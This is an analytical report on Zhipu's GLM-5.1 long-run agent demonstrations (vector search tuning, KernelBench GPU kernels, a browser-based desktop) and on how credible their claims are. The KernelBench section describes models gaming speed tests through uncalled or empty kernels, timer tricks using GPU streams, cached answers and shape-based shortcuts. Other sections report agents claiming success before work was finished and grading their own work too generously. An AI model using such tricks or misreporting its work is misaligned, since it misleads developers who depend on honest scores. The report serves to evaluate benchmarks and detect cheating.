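GLM-5.1 dealt with this by grouping the clusters into super-clusters. The program first compares a query with the centres of the super-clusters, then with the centres of the clusters inside the most promising ones. Lushbinary reports that it searched only the top 33 super-clusters. If there were 132 in all, each query would need 132 comparisons at the first level and about 1,000 at the second, or about 1,130 instead of the original 4,000. This two-level routing raised the score to 18,400.

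For the last step, GLM-5.1 also stored the centres with one byte per number. This made them smaller and let the program use VNNI, processor instructions that can multiply and add four times as many one-byte numbers at once as four-byte ones. GLM-5.1 added early pruning, which lets the program skip more distant clusters once it has found good candidates in the nearest ones, so easy queries finish sooner. The final score was 21,472.

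| Change | Iteration | QPS afterwards | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| First delivered version | Assumed to be the start | 3,108 | |
| Clusters and half precision | About 90 | 6,400 | 2.06× |
| One thread per query | Between 90 and 240 | 10,400 | 1.63× |
| One-byte scoring, then reranking | About 240 | 13,400 | 1.29× |
| Shorter shortlist | After 240 | 15,500 | 1.16× |
| Two-level routing | After 240 | 18,400 | 1.19× |
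| One-byte routing and early pruning | By 655 | 21,472 | 1.17× |

The figures 10,400, 15,500 and 18,400 come only from Lushbinary, which sells AI coding services and took its data from Zhipu's publications. The other scores also appear in VentureBeat or in Zhipu's own text.

### The staircase and the dips in recall

The table probably overstates the gains from the jumps in Zhipu's staircase. The 2.06 in the second row includes whatever GLM-5.1 gained by tuning the full scan during the first 90 iterations, and separating that gain from the effect of switching to clusters would require the complete series of 655 scores.

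On Zhipu's graph, red crosses mark the versions whose recall fell below 95 per cent. Lushbinary notes that they appear mostly around changes of method. Each new method misses neighbours in a new way. When GLM-5.1 introduced clusters, for example, a query near the edge of one cluster could have its true neighbour in an adjacent cluster that the program did not search. Suppose the first version searches 30 clusters and finds 91 per cent of the neighbours. The agent might then raise the number to 80, which brings recall back above 95 per cent and is still much faster than the full scan.

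In *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, Zhipu calls this a "break-fix" cycle and "a hallmark of effective optimization". That gives the dips slightly too much credit, because any search that tries bold changes will often break the recall rule. The repairs are more informative. GLM-5.1 recovered after every reported change, which automatic optimisers do not always manage. *LLM-Guided ANN Index Optimization for Human-Object Interaction Retrieval* (2026) compares several ways to choose the settings of a ready-made search index, with SIFT-1M as one of the tests and a required recall of 90 per cent. One of them, a statistical method called Bayesian optimisation, settled on very fast settings whose recall hovered around the threshold, and it did not recover within its 50 iterations.

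In the same comparison, an agent that could adjust only four settings on SIFT-1M reached an average score of 1,184.5. Random search reached 1,143.6, 3.5 per cent less, and grid search reached 1,174.4 and found its best settings by the fifth iteration. So an agent that can only adjust settings on this dataset hardly beats random search. GLM-5.1 could rewrite the whole program, and most of its 6.9-fold gain probably came from doing so. This supports Zhipu's emphasis on structural change. It also suggests that a short script could have done much of the tuning between those changes at a fraction of the cost.

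### How strategic were the changes?

Zhipu counts six structural changes. Shortening the shortlist is hard to count as one, because it alters a setting of the two-stage method that GLM-5.1 already had. Moving to one thread per query changes how the program divides its work more than how it searches. The count therefore depends on what one calls a strategy, though the changes are equally useful either way.

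The timing of the first change is a bigger problem for Zhipu's story. Clustering is a textbook solution, and Zhipu itself lists IVF among the techniques the task requires a model to know. A programmer with experience of vector search would probably have started with some kind of index. GLM-5.1 seems to have spent about 90 iterations on the full scan, which at the average rate is more than 800 tool calls, or 16 times the total the standard test allows. It did eventually leave the local optimum, without help if Zhipu's account is right.

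After iteration 90, GLM-5.1 stayed with clusters. The main alternative is a graph index such as HNSW, which links each vector to some of its near neighbours and searches by moving from one vector to the next. Zhipu also lists HNSW as required knowledge, but none of the six changes was a switch to it. GLM-5.1 may have tried a graph index and rejected it, or it may have spent 565 iterations refining the first good approach it found.

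A graph index was worth trying. In *341x Faster*, the developer bledden describes a Rust vector database with an HNSW index that went from 52 to 17,746 QPS on SIFT-1M after 11 optimisations. The machines and test procedures differ, so that result isn't directly comparable with GLM-5.1's 21,472 QPS. The project's 341-fold speedup does make GLM-5.1's 6.9-fold gain look less impressive, but any such multiple depends largely on how slow the first version was.

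### What each further iteration bought

Only two points on the curve have both a score and an approximate iteration number: 6,400 QPS near iteration 90 and 13,400 near iteration 240. If 3,108 QPS marks the start and 21,472 the end, these two points divide the run into three stretches. The average gain per iteration in each is

gain per iteration = (QPS at end ÷ QPS at start)^(1 ÷ number of iterations) − 1

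| Stretch | Iterations | Total gain | Gain per iteration | Iterations needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to about 90 | 90 | 2.1× | 0.8% | 86 |
| About 90 to 240 | 150 | 2.1× | 0.5% | 141 |
| About 240 to 655 | 415 | 1.6× | 0.1% | 610 |

The last stretch took up 63 per cent of the iterations and produced the smallest proportional gain. At that pace, GLM-5.1 would have needed about as many iterations as the entire run to double its score again. The slowdown was slightly milder in absolute terms, with GLM-5.1 adding about 37 QPS per iteration in the first stretch, 47 in the second and 19 in the third.

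The assumption about the start is shaky. A full scan in ordinary precision reads 512 megabytes per query, so 3,108 queries per second would require about 1.6 terabytes per second, several times what the main memory of an ordinary server can deliver. The program could have reduced these reads by comparing each block of vectors with many queries before fetching the next one, Zhipu might have used an exceptionally large machine, or the version that reached 3,108 might no longer have been a simple full scan. A program that already shares its reads between queries is not a first draft, and the phrase "initial production version" is consistent with earlier, slower attempts. If GLM-5.1 reached 3,108 only at iteration 40, for instance, its gain per iteration from there to iteration 90 was about 1.5 per cent.

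The slowdown after iteration 240 would hold even if GLM-5.1 had found its best version early and its later attempts had failed. If it had reached 21,472 at iteration 500, the gain per iteration in the last stretch would be about 0.2 per cent, still well below the 0.5 per cent of the stretch before.

*A Leap Forward for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* reports that GLM-5.1 "didn't plateau after 50 or 100 submissions", and the scores support this. The returns still diminished, as they do for human programmers, because each change removed some inefficiency and left less for the next one to remove. Whether another 60 per cent improvement justifies the 415 iterations after iteration 240 depends on the use. A company that runs a thousand database servers would gladly pay for them, while someone with a single lightly used server would have stopped at iteration 240 or sooner.

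### An unequal comparison

The standard test stopped Claude Opus 4.6 after 50 turns, when it had reached 3,547 QPS, so the result can't establish VentureBeat's claim that Opus "reached a performance ceiling" there. At its average of nine tool calls per iteration, GLM-5.1 would have reached about iteration five or six after 50 calls, long before it introduced clusters. If its score then was near 3,108 QPS, Opus was about 14 per cent ahead at a similar stage.

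If the long run proves that 50 turns are too few to show what a model can do, then they were also too few for Opus, and the sixfold lead over Opus is weak evidence of which model is better. To show that Opus had reached its limit, Zhipu would need to run it for longer.

Zhipu has published no run of Opus 4.6 or GLM-5 without the limit. The GLM-5 run would matter more for the claim about strategy, because GLM-5 is Zhipu's own example of a model that runs out of ideas. Zhipu had everything it needed to demonstrate this on the database task. Without that run, we can't tell whether GLM-5 would have levelled off at 5,000 QPS or found clustering at iteration 60.

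Zhipu also reports only one run, and luck can matter a great deal in a search like this. In *LLM-Guided ANN Index Optimization for Human-Object Interaction Retrieval*, the final scores of Bayesian optimisation ranged from 471 to 1,174, though only the random seed differed between runs. A second GLM-5.1 run might reach 25,000 QPS or get stuck at 8,000. Zhipu does not say whether this was its only attempt or the best of several. It could also have split the same 6,000 calls into 120 separate sessions of 50, and later studies have directly tested whether one long run beats many restarts.

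### Known techniques

Engineers had used the main techniques in the run for years. *GaussDB-Vector* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a database from Tsinghua University and Huawei that combines inverted lists with clusters stored in one block, careful use of the processor's cache, and hardware acceleration. Language models had also worked on this problem. *CRINN* trained a model to write faster search code by rewarding it for the measured speed of its programs, and tested the results on six standard datasets. GLM-5.1's parameters, by contrast, stayed fixed during its run, so it could keep what it learned only in its context window or its files.

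GLM-5.1's training data very likely covered all of these methods, and possibly SIFT-1M itself, which appears in many papers and tutorials. The run is therefore poor evidence of invention, but better evidence of engineering skill. GLM-5.1 had to pick suitable methods, write working Rust for each, measure which part of the program was slowest, and restore the recall each time it broke. That skill is valuable, since most programmers spend their days applying known techniques. A task with fewer published solutions would be a harder test of what the model does when it has run out of known methods.

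There seems to be no published replication. One would be harder to find because the challenge shares its name with a widely used tool, *VectorDBBench*, whose leaderboard is hosted by the database company Zilliz. That tool compares finished vector databases and does not test coding agents. Cost is not much of an obstacle to repeating the run, since the input for 6,000 calls would cost less than $2,000 at Zhipu's prices, even if every call filled the context window. Anyone who repeated it would need Zhipu's prompts and loop, and the same processor, because QPS figures from different machines can't be compared. On different hardware, a replication could still check whether GLM-5.1 again moves from a full scan to clusters on its own, and how many iterations it needs.

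## The GPU kernel comparison

Zhipu gave four models the same GPU kernel problems and the same maximum number of turns, and published a curve for each model. The kernel test is the only one of the three demonstrations with such a comparison.

### What makes a kernel faster

A GPU, or graphics processor, does most of the arithmetic in machine learning. A kernel is a program that performs one piece of this arithmetic on the GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Researchers usually write their models in PyTorch, a Python library that comes with kernels for common operations. In its default "eager" mode, PyTorch launches a separate kernel for each operation. Each kernel reads its input from the GPU's memory and writes its output back there, even if the next kernel needs that output immediately.

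Suppose part of a model adds 1 to each of 100 million numbers, replaces negative results with zero and doubles the rest. The numbers take up 400 megabytes. Three separate kernels each read and write all of them, while a *fused* kernel reads each number once, performs all three steps and writes the result:

three kernels: 3 × 2 × 400 MB = 2.4 GB

one fused kernel: 2 × 400 MB = 0.8 GB

The Nvidia H100 GPU that Zhipu used can move about 3.35 terabytes per second. At that rate, fusion cuts the minimum time from 0.72 to 0.24 milliseconds.

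Launching kernels takes time too. If a computer needs 5 microseconds to launch each of 200 kernels and the GPU finishes each in 2, the GPU spends most of its time waiting. A CUDA Graph records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single launch. In this hypothetical example, the running time could fall from 1 millisecond to about 0.4 without changing the calculations. According to *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, GLM-5.1 used both fusion and CUDA Graphs. It also wrote its own kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU programming, and in Triton, a simpler language.

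*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 250 pieces of PyTorch code for language models to speed up. Level 1 has single operations, and Level 2 has short sequences of them. Level 3, which Zhipu chose, has 50 complete machine-learning models, such as the image-recognition network VGG and the small language model MiniGPT. For each, the agent must write a program that runs faster than the PyTorch reference and gives the same outputs, apart from small rounding differences.

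### Four models with 1,200 turns each

Each problem ran in an isolated container with one H100, and the agent had up to 1,200 turns. Zhipu's figure of more than 24 hours probably describes 50 problems run in parallel, which would allow about 72 seconds per turn, a realistic time for writing, compiling and timing a kernel. Running the problems one after another in 24 hours would allow only 1.4 seconds per turn.

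| Model or compiler | Final speedup | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2× | Still rising at the end |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.6× | Still improving after 1,000 turns |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.8× | Flattened early, but after GLM-5 |
| GLM-5 | 2.6× | Rose quickly, then flattened early |
| PyTorch compiler, strongest setting | 1.49× | |
| PyTorch compiler, default setting | 1.15× | |

PyTorch's compiler fuses operations automatically, and at its strongest setting it also tries several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. It takes one line of code to use, so it is a fairer baseline for practical value than eager mode. GLM-5.1's programs were about 2.4 times as fast as those the compiler produced at its strongest setting.

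These results support Zhipu's claim about sustained improvement better than the database run does. GLM-5 had the same number of turns but stopped gaining much sooner, so more time alone would probably not have closed the gap. But Opus 4.6 also kept improving for longer than its predecessor, and it finished ahead of GLM-5.1. Opus 4.6 reached 1.5 times the speedup of Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.1 reached 1.4 times that of GLM-5. Staying productive for longer therefore seems to be common to newer models from both companies, not special to GLM-5.1. The text of Zhipu's announcement gives the 1.4-fold gain over GLM-5 but leaves out Opus 4.6's score.

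The equal turn limit doesn't ensure equal computation, because one model may reason longer before each tool call or make more calls per turn. Opus 4.6 could have used twice as many tokens as GLM-5.1 within the same 1,200 turns. Plotting the results against tokens or cost as well would show whether Opus's lead came from better decisions or from more computation.

### Averaging fifty speedups

Each score in the table is a geometric mean, which multiplies the speedups and takes a root instead of adding them and dividing:

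geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1 ÷ n)

Speedups of 1, 2 and 13.5 on three problems have a product of 27, so their geometric mean is the cube root of 27, or 3.0. Their ordinary mean is 5.5, mostly because of the 13.5. The geometric mean suits ratios because opposite changes cancel out. If one program runs twice as fast and another half as fast, the geometric mean is 1, while the ordinary mean is 1.25, which looks like an overall improvement.

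The research organisation METR used the same kind of average for KernelBench in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). It counted a problem as 1 if every attempt was slower than the reference, since a user would then keep the original code. Zhipu must have had a similar rule for failures, because a single zero would make the whole average zero.

The geometric mean reduces the effect of outliers but doesn't remove it. Zhipu capped each speedup at 50, and raising one problem's speedup from 1 to 50 still increases the average of 50 problems by about 8 per cent. Opus 4.6's entire lead over GLM-5.1 could come from three problems, if Opus reached the cap on them while GLM-5.1 scored 3.6 and the two tied on the other 47. Similar gaps on five or six problems would account for GLM-5.1's lead over GLM-5. The averages therefore can't show whether a model was better on most problems or found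 very effective shortcuts on a few, but the 50 individual scores would.

The average also hides changes of strategy. When GLM-5.1 doubles the speed of one program by switching to a new method, the mean rises by only 1.4 per cent. Averaged over fifty programs, these jumps look like steady improvement, so the curve can't distinguish structural changes from gradual tuning. Zhipu says the model made every decision itself. This would be notable if the code histories confirmed it, because months later it was still normal for people to help when progress stalled. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), people left the kernel code to the agents but stepped in when the search stalled, usually to push for bolder changes or supply a reference the agents had failed to find.

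### How to score well without doing the work

KernelBench measures whether a program's outputs match the reference outputs and how long the program takes, so an agent could score well by producing matching outputs quickly without doing the calculation.

*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's team at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists several tricks that models have used. Some models wrote a kernel but never called it, leaving the work to an ordinary PyTorch function. Others wrote a kernel that did nothing, which passed because the test read its output from memory that still held the reference program's answer. A third trick exploits GPU "streams", which are separate queues of work. If the timer measures one stream while the calculation runs on another, the timer stops before the calculation is finished.

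Reported speedups can then be absurdly large. In some early runs in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, agents reported more than 1,000-fold gains because their kernels stored the first answer and returned it on every later call. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 374-fold speedup on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive, so GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned any input with the test data's shape unchanged and ran a correct kernel for all other shapes.

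Some original KernelBench problems made this easy. One pattern took the mean of a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The mean of n such fractions is always 1 ÷ n, so a program can return the answer without reading the input. METR's quality filters removed 43 tasks across the three levels for this and other faults. The Stanford team later repaired many of the faulty tasks, and at Level 3 it changed recurrent networks that had carried information over from one call to the next.

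The hardware itself provides one useful check. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 can perform at most 990 trillion per second in the half-precision format that the Stanford team uses as its example:

137 billion ÷ 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 milliseconds

A kernel that reports a time below the physical limit has skipped some of the work or manipulated the timer. Checking against that limit catches only the crudest cheating, since a kernel can skip half the work and still stay above it. Even so, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, found physically impossible scores in live programming competitions, along with manipulated timers that got past the verifier.

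### Two language models as auditors

VentureBeat reports that Zhipu's solutions were "independently audited". Lushbinary's *GLM-5.1 for GPU Kernel Optimization* (2026) identifies the auditors as two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both at very high reasoning settings. Each had to check that a solution did not exploit the benchmark, worked with arbitrary new inputs and kept all its computation on the default stream. Zhipu then counted the lower of the speedups from the two audits.

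This was a serious precaution. The stream rule blocks the timing trick, the new inputs would expose the ReLU shortcut if they included negative numbers, and taking the lower result means that one auditor can reduce a score by flagging a problem. But the audit was not fully independent, because Zhipu organised it and Opus 4.6 was both a judge and the winning contestant. There is no sign that Opus's judging favoured its own code, but a model may well fail to flag a trick in another model's code that it would treat as acceptable in its own.

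Zhang and colleagues tried a similar audit on 453 kernels that had passed their stricter tests, which were designed to catch cheats, and still beat PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read the code separately and agreed on six suspects. Human reviewers found that four of these were cheats and two were legitimate. The number of cheats that both models missed is unknown, because the reviewers checked only those six.

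A kernel can also be correct on every input but fast only on the ones in the test. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 optimise kernels for Apple's GPUs, then tried the winners on settings the models had not seen. Of 53 wins, 16 failed to carry over. Some of the programs checked for the test settings and ran highly tuned code for them, but were slow or gave wrong answers on other settings. Gallego classes some of the 16 failures as gaming and others as overfitting or harmless, and concludes that a test must measure speed on new settings as well as correctness. The account of Zhipu's audit mentions only that solutions had to work on new inputs, a requirement that a slow fallback would meet.

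Reasonable people disagree about which optimizations count as cheating. Zhang and colleagues treat writing a kernel for one input size as normal engineering, because CUDA programmers often do this. A company loses nothing from this if it always runs its model on images of the same size, but most of the speedup may disappear if it receives inputs of many sizes.

An audit of the kernels also can't show whether the reference they are compared with is slow. Zhang and colleagues point to TF32, which rounds numbers slightly so that the GPU's specialised matrix units can process them. It can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times faster, and one line of PyTorch turns it on. When they turned it on for the reference and added stricter correctness tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Each model wrote its kernels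 in a single turn and had five tries per problem, so these results can't be compared with GLM-5.1's 3.6 after 1,200 turns.

GLM-5.1's figure could still include some of the same inflation. Zhipu's tolerance for rounding errors was 0.0001, ten times stricter than the one Zhang and colleagues used, and it probably excluded many kernels that relied on TF32. A slow reference would also have raised all four models' scores, so it casts more doubt on the size of the speedups than on the models' ranking.

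The practical gain may be smaller for another reason. Companies that serve large language models already use highly tuned kernels for most of the work. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) estimates that generated kernels could address only 8.9 to 16.8 per cent of the running time of transformers, the type of network behind these models. If an agent made 16.8 per cent of a program 3.6 times as fast, the whole program would speed up by 14 per cent:

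1 ÷ (0.832 + 0.168 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.14

The estimate is based on the simpler Level 1 problems and one type of GPU. The addressable share was much higher for recommendation systems, at 58.2 per cent.

### Kernel tests by others

The outside kernel benchmarks from later in 2026 cover GLM-5.1's successors. One engineer runs KernelBench-Mega, which is separate from the Stanford benchmark despite its name. It requires a "megakernel" that fuses a long calculation into a single launch. In a funding proposal on Manifund, the engineer promises to publish the full transcript of every run and reports disqualifying several impressive results after audits. The transcripts would let anyone look for tricks that the audits missed, which is more than Zhipu offers.

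PulseAugur's *Claude Opus 4.8 leads KernelBench-Mega benchmark, outperforming NVIDIA GPUs* reports that GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model on KernelBench-Mega. Opus 4.8 led with a speedup of up to 19.4 on Nvidia's B200, a newer GPU than the H100. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that Claude Fable 5 reached 18.71 on a different GPU, with what one of the benchmark's maintainers called its first genuine megakernel. As in Zhipu's test, a GLM model was near the top, behind an Anthropic model.

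*MetaKernelBench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 and its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 74 problems in two kernel languages, CuTe DSL and TIRx. The agents had 40 minutes per attempt and could submit up to ten versions for feedback. The speedups below include only the kernels that passed.

| Model | Passed, CuTe DSL | Speedup | Passed, TIRx | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.6% | 3.9× | 97.3% | 6.1× |
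| GLM-5.3 | 90.5% | 4.4× | 94.6% | 6.2× |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.3% | 5.7× | 63.5% | 7.9× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 1.8× | 100% | 2.4× |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.0% | 2.7× | 77.0% | 4.7× |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 64.9% | 4.4× | 62.2% | 8.7× |

When GLM-5.3's kernels worked, they were about as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but they failed somewhat more often. Failed problems drop out of a model's average speed, so failing on the hard ones can make its kernels look faster than they are. Each attempt also lasted only 40 minutes, so the test can't show whether GLM-5.3 would have kept improving for a day.

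A second part of the experiment is more relevant to long runs. The agents kept notes in plain language, and Chen and colleagues gave these to a fresh copy of the same model working on the same problem in the other programming language. GLM-5.3 did better on average with notes, by 6.7 per cent in one direction and 17.9 per cent in the other, but it did worse on between a fifth and 30 per cent of the problems. The most common cause of the worse results was that it relied on a wrong claim in the notes without testing it, usually that some approach would not work. In one case, the agent that wrote the notes had ruled out a method of speeding up a step-by-step calculation. The new agent cited the notes and left that part in ordinary PyTorch, although GLM-5.3 had written a working kernel for it without notes.

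An agent in a day-long run depends on its own earlier notes in a similar way. If it hastily writes "tried this, doesn't help" in the first hour, its results can stop improving for the rest of the run, even if the model has learned the better method and could make it work.

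## The desktop built in eight hours

The eight-hour figure in Zhipu's publicity comes from the third demonstration, in which GLM-5.1 built a desktop environment, the part of an operating system that users see, including windows, a taskbar and small programs such as a calculator. The task had no score such as queries per second, so the evidence consists of Zhipu's description and a video of the code changes.

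Novita AI, a cloud company that sells access to the model, describes the set-up in the most detail. The prompt asked for a Linux-style desktop environment as a web application. GLM-5.1 started with no code or design mock-ups and got no human feedback. Between rounds, the harness only sent the model back to review its own output. Novita AI writes that most models produce a static taskbar and a placeholder window and then report the job as finished.

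In *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, Zhipu reports more than 1,200 steps in exactly eight hours:

8 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,200 steps = 24 seconds per step

The first meaningful result appeared after 20 minutes, or about 50 steps at the average pace. By the end, the desktop had a file browser, a terminal, a text editor, a system monitor, a calculator and games, according to The Decoder. No person tested or reviewed the code during the run. GLM-5.1 wrote some regression tests, which check that new changes haven't broken old features, and its code passed them. (Some coverage also credits this run with 655 iterations, but those belong to the database run.)

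Zhipu also mentions a 4.8-megabyte file that came with the desktop. If GLM-5.1 had written all of it, at about four characters per token, it would have needed to write continuously at

4,800,000 characters ÷ 4 ÷ 28,800 seconds ≈ 42 tokens per second

That would leave no time for reading files, running tests or reviewing anything, so the file probably contains libraries, fonts or images from elsewhere.

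The exact eight hours is also suspicious, because a model left to stop when the desktop was finished would be unlikely to stop right on the hour. Someone probably set the limit in advance, in which case eight hours is how long Zhipu let the loop run.

It is also unclear how much of the plan came from a person. Novita AI writes that the model "decided the whole roadmap itself", but Zhipu's own text begins with an architecture blueprint that someone drew during the day and handed to GLM-5.1 before going to bed. The blueprint may only be scene-setting, since the text promotes the idea of software that works while its owner sleeps. If it existed, GLM-5.1 had help deciding what to build, which is one of the hardest parts of an open-ended task.

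### A Linux desktop in a browser tab

Zhipu calls the result "a fully functional Linux desktop system". On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, the developer gavinray called this "disingenuous" because the desktop is, according to the fine print, a web application. The wording of the prompt supports this criticism. GLM-5.1 built a web page that imitates a Linux desktop, which is much easier than building a real one because the browser already provides much of the functionality.

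| Part | On a real Linux desktop | In the simplest web version |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Combines the output of separate programs on one screen and sends mouse and keyboard input to the right one | Boxes that the user can drag around a page |
| File browser | Reads and changes files on the disk | Lists files kept in the browser's own storage |
| Terminal | Runs real commands and programs | Recognises a fixed set of commands and prints suitable replies |
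| System monitor | Reads processor and memory use from the operating system | Shows invented figures |

GLM-5.1 may have done better than the last column indicates. If the web application has a server behind it, the terminal could run real commands there. Without one, most of the system monitor would have to be fake, because a web page alone can't detect which programs are running on the user's computer.

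Zhipu's list of features also includes a VPN manager, which on a real computer reroutes network traffic. A web page can display VPN settings but can't reroute the computer's traffic. Either the VPN manager only displays settings, or Zhipu is describing a different run from the one whose prompt Novita AI reports. The code would show which is true, but Zhipu has apparently not published it.

A good web desktop takes work, because windows have to overlap correctly and a file saved in the editor should show up in the file browser. Web desktops are a popular hobby project among web developers, so GLM-5.1's training data probably included many examples.

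Gavinray also objected to Zhipu's claim of 50 applications "from scratch", and guessed that the desktop's browser and several other applications were probably iframes. An iframe displays one web page inside another and takes a single line of code. Using one is a sensible way to put a browser inside a web page. The count is still unimpressive, because 1,200 steps spread over 50 applications average 24 steps, or less than ten minutes, for each, which is enough to build a calculator but not a serious text editor.

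Another developer in the Hacker News discussion would have preferred an attempt at a real desktop environment, even a failed one, to "only a replica". The developer found Claude's C compiler more interesting, despite its messy code and the slow programs it produced. The preference is partly a matter of taste, but a real desktop would also have been better evidence, because people could have tested it with thousands of existing Linux programs. The replica only had to run programs that GLM-5.1 had written for it.

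### Judging work without a score

After each round, GLM-5.1 had to decide what was missing and whether the existing features worked. In the database run, it could check the second with a benchmark within minutes, but a desktop feature can look finished without working. For example, the editor's save button might display "Saved" without storing the file. A model that reviews the code will find a button, a save function and a message, and may mark the feature as done. To find the fault, it has to save a file, close the editor and try to reopen the file.

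The regression tests help only if they check the right thing. If GLM-5.1 treated the message as proof that the file was saved, it could write a test that looked only for the message, and that test would pass even if the file had not been saved.

GLM-5.1 also accepts only text as input, so it couldn't look at a screenshot of its desktop. Yet Zhipu lists visual consistency among the qualities the model had to judge. It could tell from the styling code that two windows used different colours, but it would easily miss a menu that covered half the screen. The harness could have had a second model describe screenshots, but the published accounts don't mention one.

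While building a harness for long runs, an engineer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that Claude tended to praise its own work confidently when grading it, even if a person could see that the work was mediocre. In one test, the engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a program for making simple video games. A single agent produced an application that looked about right, but the games were broken. Characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. The fault was in the connection between two parts of the code, and nothing on the screen showed it.

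The engineer then split the work among three agents. A planner expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would. The evaluator checked specific behaviours, including 27 for the level editor, and sent the generator a list of faults. This time the game was playable, although a wall the character couldn't jump over blocked part of one level. The run cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's.

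A separate evaluator can still be too lenient. In early runs, Claude found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer compared its verdicts with his own over several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable, and the evaluator still missed faults in deeply nested features. With the newer Opus 4.6, the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks the model could already do reliably but still helped with harder ones. GLM-5.1 may therefore have managed the simple parts of the desktop well without a separate evaluator.

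The Anthropic experiments also suggest that later versions aren't always better. In website-design runs of up to four hours, scores generally rose and then levelled off, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. Zhipu could check this on its desktop by using the saved changes to restore the versions from 20 minutes, two hours, four hours and eight hours, then asking people to use and rate them without knowing the order. If the two-hour version did as well as the last, the remaining six hours would have added little that users noticed.

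Claude also changed strategy in one of these design runs. After nine versions of a conventional website for a Dutch art museum, it discarded the approach and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. The gallery was Claude's idea, but the harness had prompted it to choose, after every evaluation, between refining the current design and trying something entirely different. Zhipu's review loop may have given GLM-5.1 similar instructions, and at least one Hacker News user asked the company to share the loop.

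### What a week of unattended work did to a browser

Outsiders have examined the code from one much larger unattended run, Cursor's week-long project to build a browser called FastRender. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, announced the browser in January 2026. Goldman reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026) that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works".

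The project began with a set-up close to Zhipu's. The Cursor engineer Wilson Lin asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a detailed plan for a browser engine, then repeatedly told it to keep going with that plan. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this failed quickly, because the model lost track of its work and often reported success when it was far from finished. GLM-5.1 may be better at such work than Opus 4.5. The desktop was also a more forgiving task, because a browser has to display pages that other people wrote, which soon exposes any missing feature.

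Lin eventually used some agents to plan and divide up the work and others to write the code, all running OpenAI models. At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, Lin told Willison in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). They made around 10 million tool calls in a week, more than 8,000 times the number of steps in the desktop run. They also had much better feedback than GLM-5.1. They could read the official web standards, the compiler reported errors in their code, and they could compare screenshots of their pages with correct ones.

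The code was poor despite all this feedback. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the 100 most recent commits compiled cleanly. One attempt stopped with 34 errors. After the criticism, Cursor added build instructions, and Willison got the browser running, though the pages it displayed had visible faults. In Lin's later demonstration, it loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. One of the agents had disabled JavaScript, which makes web pages interactive.

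The Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) measured how hard the code would be to change. The firm gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which put it in the bottom five per cent, and 2.1 for architecture, because its parts depend too heavily on one another. It estimated that a change would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The analysis did not test how well the browser displays pages. The firm sells the software it used for the rating, so it has an interest in finding problems. But R&D World quotes a similar verdict from Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo. He called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" and said that people should set the patterns for agents to follow.

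Cursor does not seem to have answered the Software Improvement Group directly, and Lin's article is the closest thing to a reply. It says that Cursor never intended the browser for outside use and expected imperfections. Requiring every commit to be correct had slowed the agents badly, so Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors and suggested a clean-up pass before any release. This is compatible with what embedding-shapes found. Thirty-four errors are very few in more than a million lines, but a single one can stop a program from compiling. If hundreds of agents keep adding errors while others fix them, the whole program may never work at any one time.

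Lin also conceded that an early version had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, and blamed the instructions. In a later run, the agents split the code into many self-contained parts. This badly broke the program at first, but they had it working again within a few days. This suggests that agents can repair a poor structure when told to, but it doesn't show that maintainability improved, because Lin gives no new rating.

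Some of FastRender's problems probably came from having many agents change the code at once, whereas GLM-5.1 worked alone, so FastRender's rating can't be used to predict the quality of the desktop's code. But the rating shows that a program can work in a demonstration and still be very hard to maintain, so a working desktop isn't enough to show that Zhipu delivered the "engineering-grade results" it promised.

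### A week's work for four developers

Zhipu estimates that the task would take four developers a week. Assuming five eight-hour days, that is 160 hours of work, or 20 times the length of GLM-5.1's run. Zhipu does not explain the estimate, name any developers who tried the task, or say what quality of work it had in mind.

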